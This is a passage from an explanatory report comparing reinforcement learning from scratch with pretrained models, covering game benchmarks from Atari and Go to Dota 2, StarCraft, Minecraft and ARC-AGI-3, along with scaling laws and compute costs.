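| Objects have misleading appearances, such as spikes that look like ice cream | 6.1 minutes |
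| As with the empty-space version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues removed | about 20 minutes |

Without the visual clues, people took about 11 times as long, died 40 times instead of three and moved around almost at random. The researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 because so many people gave up, which also means the average may understate the difficulty.

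In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players who know what a key is for can tell which goals are worth trying. The agents trained from scratch in the last section mostly got that information from their designers. The general idea that distinct objects are worth investigating helped players even more than knowing what each object was.

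This knowledge explains part of the gap between people and RL agents, but probably not all of it. Dubey and colleagues also tested a simpler game that an agent could solve. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while a curiosity-driven agent needed about 4 million with either. Removing the familiar graphics cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Even if people had slowed down by a factor of 11, as they did in the harder game, they would have needed about 120 times fewer actions than the agent.

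Some of the players' remaining advantage also comes from prior knowledge, since they still expected things to fall and games to have goals. The agent was from 2017, so a current one might do much better. The 2017 agent also had a little built-in knowledge. It took nearly twice as long when matching objects no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network assumes that similar patterns mean similar things.

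Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a random agent collected almost four times as much reward as they did. An agent without human assumptions could do better when those assumptions are wrong, although few everyday tasks resemble this game.

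Pretrained models can bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent using GPT-6 Astra the source code of environments such as StarCraft battles and simple grid worlds. The agent wrote, tested and revised programs to control the players. These programs matched or beat standard RL agents with far less interaction, and on some tasks the first attempt worked. However, the coding agent could read the exact rules and rewards, which the RL agents had to discover, and the comparison leaves out pretraining compute.

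### One agent for many games

Every agent in the record table learned each game separately, starting from random weights each time. Zhang and colleagues trained a single agent on all 26 games, still with 100,000 actions in each. Its mean score was 110.4% and its median 37.7%, compared with 114.3% and 42.5% when they trained 26 separate agents with STORM, the method they had built on. The single agent did almost as well and took up half the storage.

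The result shows that one agent can hold many skills, but the agent's design suggests that learning one game did little to make the others easier. The agent has 12 image encoders and 12 expert networks, and it assigns each game one encoder and three experts. All the games also pass through one shared network. Removing that network reduced performance only slightly, much less than removing the experts did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little structure the 26 games have in common.

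In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) looked at whether larger models help. With a separate world model for each game, making the model larger improved its predictions in 12 games and made them worse in six. In two games the predictions got worse and then better, and in the other six they hardly changed. With one world model for all 26 games, a larger model never did worse once it was big enough to fit its training data. Training on a variety of games seems to protect a large model from overfitting, which is encouraging for scaling up training from scratch.

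But at the same size, the specialised models still predicted their own games better than the shared model did. The data came from expert agents that Kim had trained for up to about 100 million steps per game. Kim recorded 100,000 steps per game from these agents, mixed with random actions, so the recordings contain situations that an agent with only two hours of play might never reach.

Neither Kim nor Zhang and colleagues tested their models on a game outside the training set, so we don't know whether practice on 26 games would make a 27th quicker to learn. That matters more for general capability than the score on any one game. If skill doesn't carry over, a general agent's total training time grows with every new task, however few hours each one takes.

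There is some evidence that agents can transfer what they learn to new levels of the same game. Atari 100k tests agents on the same layouts they trained on, so Chen and colleagues also used Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. After training on 200 levels of a game, their agent averaged 0.40 on unseen levels, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The improvement was largest in games with frequent rewards and smaller in mazes where rewards are rare. Training took 25 million steps, 250 times the Atari 100k limit, and the new levels had the same rules and goals as the training levels.

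## Large training runs that used no human data

Agents on the Atari 100k benchmark get less than two hours of play. Other agents trained from scratch have had thousands of years of play, and some of them beat world champions. The clearest success is in Go, where DeepMind trained one program with human games and another without.

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and was given only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while the older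 version used 48.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the 100–0 score doesn't measure the value of human data. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. For a fairer test, they trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves from KGS, an online Go server. This player was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

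Developers today rarely stop at imitation, so AlphaGo Master is a more relevant opponent. It began with human games and then used the same RL algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, though it also kept some hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89 games to 11. In this case RL from scratch produced a stronger program than human data followed by RL, but the match doesn't show which program needed less compute.

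At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, self-play in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run needed over a trillion passes through the network, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP given the network's size. Learning from the finished games took only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so nearly all the compute went on playing them. A network that imitates people doesn't need to play those games. If it trained on as many positions, AlphaGo Zero could have used up to 90 times as much compute by the time it caught up. Go is therefore probably a real example of self-play overtaking imitation as compute increases, since human data took far less compute up to a strong human level and self-play kept improving beyond it.

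### How the search and the network improve each other

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 to +1. Before choosing a move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

U ∝ P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations of that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with high-probability moves and gradually shifts to those with high average estimates. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

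Suppose the network gives a capture 60% and a quiet defensive move 10%. The search discovers that the capture loses a large group of stones five moves later, so it spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on the defensive move. The search's probability for that move is then 75%. Training pushes the network's 10% towards 75%, and the next search starts from a better guess. The network learns by reducing

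(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The search's probabilities are π, and z is +1 or −1 depending on who won the game.

An untrained network's estimates are meaningless, but the rules give a correct score to any simulation that reaches the end of the game. The network therefore learns first about the last few moves, and what it learns spreads back to earlier ones, as the reward did in the corridor. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later preferred some new ones. It was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

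### From Go to chess and Atari

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate training run for each. In chess, it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 to train the network. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 28 games and drew the rest while examining about 1/900 as many positions per second.

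AlphaZero's search uses a perfect copy of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which has to learn what its moves lead to. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part predicts how those numbers change after a possible action and what reward follows, and a third predicts good moves and the likely outcome. The numbers don't have to describe the board or screen, as long as the predictions are accurate.

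MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model still worked well when the search had ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. On 57 Atari games, it reached a median human-normalised score of 2,041% with 20 billion frames per game, and a version that reused old games reached 731% with 200 million frames. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model is less accurate in Atari.

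Board games suit self-play for several reasons:

- The program has the exact rules or can learn them from play.
- A computer can play millions of games cheaply.
- Every game ends with a clear result.
- The opponent is always about as good as the learner.

When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, they hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding. DeepMind later predicted protein structures very accurately with AlphaFold, but it trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had already measured. Protein folding has no opponent, and simulating it precisely takes far more computation than simulating a game of Go.

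### Dota 2: self-play with a very detailed reward

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A player sees only part of the map, and an agent makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned by playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

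The run used 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of Ord's figure for pretraining a leading model. OpenAI (2019) puts the agent's experience at about 45,000 years of play. Someone who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate 3.3 years, about 1/13,000 as much. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for planning over long periods, but found that PPO was enough at this scale. It also warned that so much experience can be impractical to collect outside a simulator.

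OpenAI changed the agent and the training set-up more than 20 times during the ten-month run, carrying over what the network had learned each time. After settling on a final design, OpenAI trained a second agent from random weights with 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the compute used for the first. The second agent beat the first in over 98% of games. The first agent's total therefore includes compute used to work out how to train it. A developer moving to a new environment would probably need a similar amount of compute for that work.

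Berner and colleagues used a lot of their own knowledge of Dota to set the rewards. Each hero (a character in the game) earned 5 points for winning. The agent also earned 0.006 for each unit of gold and 6 for destroying a barracks. It lost 1 when its hero died and 0.15 for every second a hero spent in the wrong part of the map. Rewards other than winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of game time, because players collect much more late in the game. Berner and colleagues describe the additional rewards as important for successful training.

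They also tried a small run that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. This agent reached 155 on their rating scale, where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105 and the agent that beat OG 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. The agent learned more slowly than with the detailed reward, but it easily beat the hand-written program. Self-play can therefore get an agent past the beginner stage in a long game with a single reward at the end. We don't know whether this agent would have reached champion level with more compute.

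OpenAI also simplified the task. The network received the positions and health of visible characters as numbers instead of reading the screen, and simple scripts decided which items to buy. OpenAI used human game data only to vary those purchases during training. The agent could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. When OpenAI tried 25, the agent reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes after several weeks, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level with them in time for the match. Adding eight heroes is a small increase in breadth compared with learning a different game.

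### StarCraft II: what happened without human games

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Unlike OpenAI Five, it started by imitating human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and that after 44 days of RL it was above 99.8%.

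They then tested how much the human games mattered, using one map and one of the game's three races. Each row from the sixth onwards adds something to the row before it.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation of human games, without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
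| Plus a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| Plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The agent trained from scratch would win only about one game in six against the "very easy" bot. Starting RL from the imitating network added just 84 points to the score from imitation alone. Most of the improvement came when human play continued to guide the agent during RL.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why self-play struggles here. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops will use aircraft badly at first and lose. To discover a good air strategy by chance, it would have to build the aircraft and use them skilfully over thousands of steps. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so while both keep using ground troops, the games stay close and the agent is rewarded often. But those rewards may only favour small improvements to a strategy the agent already has.

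Self-play can also cycle between strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that included older versions and agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. In the simplified test, adding these specialist opponents raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

The score of 149 strongly suggests that human data saved a great deal of training, but it is only weak evidence that StarCraft is impossible to learn without that data. The test stopped at 10¹⁰ steps. OpenAI Five trained for 45,000 years, or about 10¹³ steps, which is a thousand times as many, and it also had detailed rewards. DeepMind designed AlphaStar around human data and removed the data only for comparison, so a system designed to explore from scratch might have done much better.

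### What the scaling laws measure

If RL from scratch improves predictably, researchers can use small runs to estimate what a large one would achieve. Several groups have measured such trends, but the trends relate different quantities.

| Researchers | Environments | What the law relates |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | Elo to compute and board size |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | Playing strength to network size, and to compute |
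| Hilton and colleagues | Video games and a digit task | Compute-based performance to network size and amount of play |
| Zheng and colleagues | Starpilot and Craftax | Elo to compute |
| Rybkin and colleagues | Simulated robots | Play needed for a fixed score to updates per step |

In Jones's experiments with Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games out of three.

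Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game about getting five in a row on a board with rotating sections. They gave each agent a strength γ, so that the odds of A beating B are γ_A/γ_B. With the best network size for each compute budget C, γ grew roughly as C^0.55. Ten times more compute multiplied an agent's odds of beating a given opponent by about 3.5, a gain of 220 Elo points. The exponents were nearly the same in both games. The best network size also grew with compute, and by this rule AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks much too small for their budgets, so larger networks might have made them stronger with the same compute.

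An agent's score in an ordinary video game may barely change for a long time and then jump when the agent learns a new skill, which makes it hard to fit a curve. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured an agent by the least compute needed, across all network sizes, to reach the same score. This measure rose smoothly with network size and the amount of play, but a developer can't tell from a prediction in these units what the agent will be able to do.

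Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied methods related to Q-learning. Like BBF, these methods can save play by making more updates per step. If σ is the number of updates per step, the amount of play needed to reach a given score is approximately

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, β and α are constants fitted to small runs. Suppose D_min is a million steps, β is also a million and α is 1. With one update per step, the agent needs 2 million steps and 2 million updates. With four, it needs 1.25 million steps but 5 million updates. No amount of extra compute can reduce the play below a million steps.

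These trends may not hold for long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) tested several RL methods on up to a billion steps of recorded experience. On complex tasks, many methods stopped improving well below full performance. Q-learning bases each estimate on a later estimate, so errors can accumulate over a long sequence. Methods that shortened the sequence improved much more with extra data.

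In every one of these studies, the tasks used to measure performance are the ones the agents trained on, or close variants.

### Attempts at breadth

Superhuman skill can have gaps even within one game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, a top Go program that learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of games, mostly by tricking KataGo into letting a large encircled group die. Few of the millions of games KataGo had played looked like these. Human players could learn the trick too.

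DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents on a huge variety of tasks in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), using XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and simple games in them. A goal might be to stand near a purple cube while keeping an opponent away from a yellow ball. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could then score in almost all of the new test games that were possible for people, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. When an agent hadn't learned how to reach a goal, it often moved objects around until it succeeded.

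DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learns to experiment deliberately. It gets several attempts at each new task and remembers the earlier ones. If a task has a hidden rule, such as that two particular objects turn into a third when they touch, the agent can test combinations on its first attempt and use what it learns on the next, without any change to its weights. Training selects tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. On new tasks, the agent adapted about as quickly as human players. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all helped.

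These two projects are the best evidence so far that RL from scratch can produce an agent that learns new tasks quickly. But the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks or used the same objects and physics. Neither project showed that an agent could transfer its skills to a different kind of environment or answer a question in English. People also designed the generator, and an agent can't learn anything from it that its designers left out.

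*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025) introduced DiscoRL, which transfers a learning rule rather than a set of skills. Many agents learn in many environments while a second network determines how each agent updates its predictions and policy. The researchers train this network so that its updates increase the agents' reward. The resulting rule beat existing ones, including MuZero's, on Atari. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to discover it.

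A better learning rule could make every later run cheaper, and developers could spread the cost of discovering it over all of them. But each new agent still starts from random weights, so it has to learn about its environment from the beginning.

*Position* (Zighem and Vie, 2026) proposes a foundation model for RL, meaning one pretrained model that can handle many new environments, trained on artificial environments instead of human data. In the prototype, a program generates random environments with between two and a few dozen states and calculates the best policy for each. A network learns to predict that policy using only incomplete statistics from exploring the environment. This is pretraining on solved examples, so it falls between RL from scratch and pretraining on human data.

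On a 5 × 5 grid where the agent has to find a goal, the prototype typically needed 6 episodes, compared with 1,205 for Q-learning and 53 for UCB-VI, an algorithm that explores systematically. On FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes, the prototype needed 27, Q-learning 1,014 and UCB-VI 46. Many of the prototype's training environments were also laid out as grids, so these tests are quite close to its training, though Zighem and Vie find it remarkable that it works in unseen environments.

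The prototype also needs a table with a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each state the action might lead to. With four actions, 50 states require about 10,000 entries and a million states require about 4 trillion. Zighem and Vie suggest describing states by their features, so that the model can treat similar ones alike, but they expect moving from 50 states to 500 would still be hard.

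## Direct comparisons on the same task: Minecraft and ARC-AGI-3

Comparing a pretrained agent with one trained from scratch on the same task gives more direct evidence than a theorem about specially built environments or two scaling curves in different units. In the two earlier comparisons of this kind, training from scratch did better in Go, but using human data did better in StarCraft.

A fair comparison would give both agents the same controls, rewards and total compute, including pretraining. Otherwise, one agent may have hundreds of times as much compute as the other, or may chop wood by tapping a button that the other has to hold down for three seconds. None of the experiments below keeps all three equal, so the differences between the set-ups matter as much as the scores.

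### Learning Minecraft from videos

Every game of Minecraft takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, find iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

OpenAI's VPT learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing it. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) collected about 270,000 hours of web video and kept the 70,000 hours that showed ordinary play without clutter such as a picture of the player's face.

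A video shows what happened but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to play while it recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that works out each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the result is already visible. If a tree trunk has just lost a block, the player was hitting it. The network got 90.6% of key presses right. OpenAI used it to label the actions in all the web videos, then trained VPT to imitate them.

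The resulting model could chop trees and make planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training on videos of the opening minutes of a game, it could make stone tools. It then learned to make diamond tools through RL, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The final agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%.

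Baker and colleagues also ran RL from random starting weights, without the pretraining. The agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is the first step. Even when the agent is already facing a tree, it has to attack for three seconds without a break to get one log, which is 60 actions in a row at VPT's rate of 20 per second. If it has a 50% chance of attacking at each step, it succeeds about once in 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) attempts.

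Pretraining on the web videos alone wasn't enough either. Without the extra training on early play before RL, the agent learned to make furnaces but not to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think the pretrained model smelted iron too rarely for RL to reinforce it.

This is the cleanest comparison available in Minecraft, because the game, controls and reward were the same with and without pretraining, but the pretrained agent used much more compute. Pretraining took about nine days on 720 GPUs (6,480 GPU-days), while the RL stage took about six days on 80 GPUs (480 GPU-days), plus tens of thousands of CPUs to run the game. With the same total GPU time, the agent without pretraining could have had about 14 times as much RL.

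At odds of one in 10¹⁸, 14 times as much RL would hardly have helped. Making the agent stick with each choice for three seconds would have helped far more, because random play would then get a log in half of its attempts. The failure is therefore strong evidence against random key presses at 20 actions a second, but much weaker evidence against RL from scratch in general.

### Diamonds with and without human data

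DreamerV3, the Atari agent that trains inside its own world model, was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it used no human data or curriculum, and that every agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps take about 58 days of continuous play.

DreamerV3 played an easier version of Minecraft, in which blocks break much faster and one action crafts an item. VPT had to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place with the mouse. DreamerV3 also earned a reward for each of 12 items, ending with the diamond. It learned without recordings of people, but its controls and rewards were based on human knowledge of the game.

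DreamerV3 learned its representations mostly by predicting its observations rather than from the reward. The paper suggests that later versions could therefore benefit from pretraining on data without rewards, and Dreamer 4 goes in that direction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recordings from OpenAI's contractors, without letting it play the game.

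Dreamer 4 learns in three stages:

1. A world model learns to predict the next frames of a recording from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learns to predict what the player does and which rewards follow, for each of several tasks.
3. The agent practises inside the world model with RL. Each imagined game starts from a moment in the recordings, and a penalty keeps the agent close to the human behaviour it learned in the second stage.

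Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get a diamond in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, using raw images and over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in 0.7% of its hour-long test games. Because it learned from human play, it counts as a pretrained agent here, even though it shares a name with DreamerV3.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 70,000 hours of web video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None | About 2,500 hours with recorded actions |
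| Play during training | 1.4 million ten-minute episodes | 100 million steps (about 1,400 hours) | None |
| Hardware | 720 V100 GPUs for nine days, then 80 GPUs for six | One A100 GPU for about nine days | 256 to 1,024 TPU-v5p chips |
| Rewards | For each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe | For each of 12 items | Predicted by a model trained on the recordings |
| Success with diamonds | Almost 20% of ten-minute episodes | Every agent found at least one during training | 0.7% of hour-long episodes |
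| Changes to the game | None | Faster block-breaking, simple crafting actions | None |

The success rates measure different things. For VPT and Dreamer 4, the rate is the share of games in which the agent got a diamond. For DreamerV3, it is the share of agents that ever found one, and those agents found diamonds only occasionally.

If the chips had run at full speed throughout, VPT's pretraining would have used about 7 × 10²² FLOP and DreamerV3's whole run about 2 × 10²⁰, roughly 300 times less. RL from scratch therefore found a first diamond with far less compute, but in a version of the game that made this far easier. We don't know how much of the difference would remain if DreamerV3 had to use VPT's controls, or if VPT had been able to break blocks as quickly as DreamerV3 could.

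Dreamer 4 also shows that the need for human data depends heavily on the method. Hafner and colleagues report that it used 100 times less data than the version of VPT that learned only from recordings. That factor fits the 270,000 hours of unfiltered video, but compared with the 70,000 hours that VPT trained on, the factor is about 28. Either way, a world model got much further with a small set of recordings than imitation did with a very large one. Much of the benefit of human data in Minecraft might therefore come from a few thousand hours of play, an amount that DreamerV3 nearly matched with its own experience.

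### ARC-AGI-3: new games without instructions

Minecraft favours agents that can learn from people, because so many people have recorded themselves playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and contests of general reasoning, tried to remove that advantage with ARC-AGI-3. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes new games that avoid words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and similarities to existing games. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. These games should suit an agent trained from scratch better than almost any other test of general ability.

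The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to steer through a maze, change a symbol until it matches another and then take it to the exit. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has already discovered. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

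The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent that takes more than five times as many actions as the person on a level.

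The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. It says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. But OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

This scoring system measures sample efficiency in a new game. It doesn't count the compute an agent uses to think between moves, or any training the agent had before the test. A pretrained model therefore benefits from its pretraining without any penalty to its score.

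### The 2025 preview, which a small network won

Before launching the full benchmark in March 2026, the foundation held a contest from July to August 2025. Developers could practise on three public games, and the foundation scored their agents on three private ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that StochasticGoose, a small network from the Swiss company Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58% and completed 18 levels. When the full benchmark launched, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

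StochasticGoose, a tiny agent trained from scratch, scored 25 times as high as the best pretrained models, but the scores aren't directly comparable. StochasticGoose played the three private preview games, while the language models played 55 others that the foundation had made harder to solve by trial and error. The scoring had probably become stricter too. The preview post describes an agent's efficiency as a percentage of a person's, whereas the 2026 formula squares it. Under that formula, an agent with 12.58% efficiency on every level would score 1.6%.

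Several other entries played the same private games, so they allow a better comparison.

| Preview entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network trained during play | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, with a small value network | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
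| Play Zero Agent | Random play with a language model that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited states | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |

StochasticGoose still won, but by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 25. It finished more levels than Fluxonian but used about 21 times as many actions. It averaged about 14,000 actions per completed level, counting actions on levels it never finished. These entries came from small teams after a month of work, so they don't show how well the best language models of 2025 could have played.

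StochasticGoose was trained from scratch, but it didn't learn from reward. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* explains that the agent's four-layer network learned to predict whether an action would change the picture on the screen. After each action, it learned from whether the picture had changed. The agent then favoured actions that it expected to change something. This saved a lot of time because there were more than 4,000 places to click, most of them useless. In one game the agent clicked nearly 350 times without any result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. It discarded everything it had learned whenever it reached a new level.

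Its developer, Dries Smit, had specialised in RL and considered using it. In an interview for Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), Smit explains that the only real reward in these games comes from finishing a level. An agent never has to play that level again, so the reward comes too late to help it learn the level. Smit also tried a curiosity reward based on the errors of a world model, but couldn't get it working in the two weeks available.

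So StochasticGoose's success is better evidence for learning by prediction, combined with its developer's good guess about what to predict, than for RL, even though ARC Prize and Tufa Labs both describe it as using a simple form of RL. Learning may not even have been necessary. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that keeps a map of the screens it has visited and systematically tries actions it hasn't used yet, starting with those on the most promising-looking objects. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the preview games.

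ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by brute force, and changed the design. In the preview, a useless action left the whole screen unchanged. In the later games, Smit says, a timer bar moves after every action, so checking whether the screen changed no longer separates useful actions from useless ones. ARC Prize also checked that a million random actions wouldn't complete any level after the first.

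### How pretrained models overtook people

The low scores at launch were partly a result of the test's set-up. The standard harness, the program that connected a model to the games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. A model that had worked out what a key did kept that information only if it had written it in its visible reply. StochasticGoose, by contrast, could store up to 200,000 experiences on each level.

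By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best official score to 7.8%. OpenAI then tested the same model on the public games, but had it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise old material instead of deleting it. With these two changes, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Outside developers got even larger gains by changing how the model approached the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema reached about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights.

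That score is weak evidence of how well a system would play unfamiliar games, because developers can study the public ones while they build a harness. In the technical report's own tests, for example, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

Results on the private games in September gave clearer evidence. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the second harness and 35.2% with the standard one.

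| Date | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | StochasticGoose | 3 private preview games | 12.58% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, standard harness | 55 semi-private games | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 55 semi-private games | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 55 semi-private games | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 55 semi-private games | 99.9% |
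| December 2026 | Tufa Labs' contest entry | Private contest games | 72.56% |

Astra learned each game by writing notes. It invented a compact notation for the objects, their positions and the effects of each control, and used it to plan long sequences of moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. This is a world model in the sense used by Richens and colleagues, but Astra built it within a single game, with no change to its weights.

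Tufa Labs, which developed StochasticGoose, had switched to pretrained models by June 2026, when its entry The Duck won a mid-contest prize. The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as StochasticGoose's "spiritual successor", runs Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model that plays by writing and running short Python programs. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and credits its gains to better base models and to showing the model the board as an image. The second and third prizes also went to entries built on Google's Gemma, another pretrained model.

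Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with OpenAI's memory features, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

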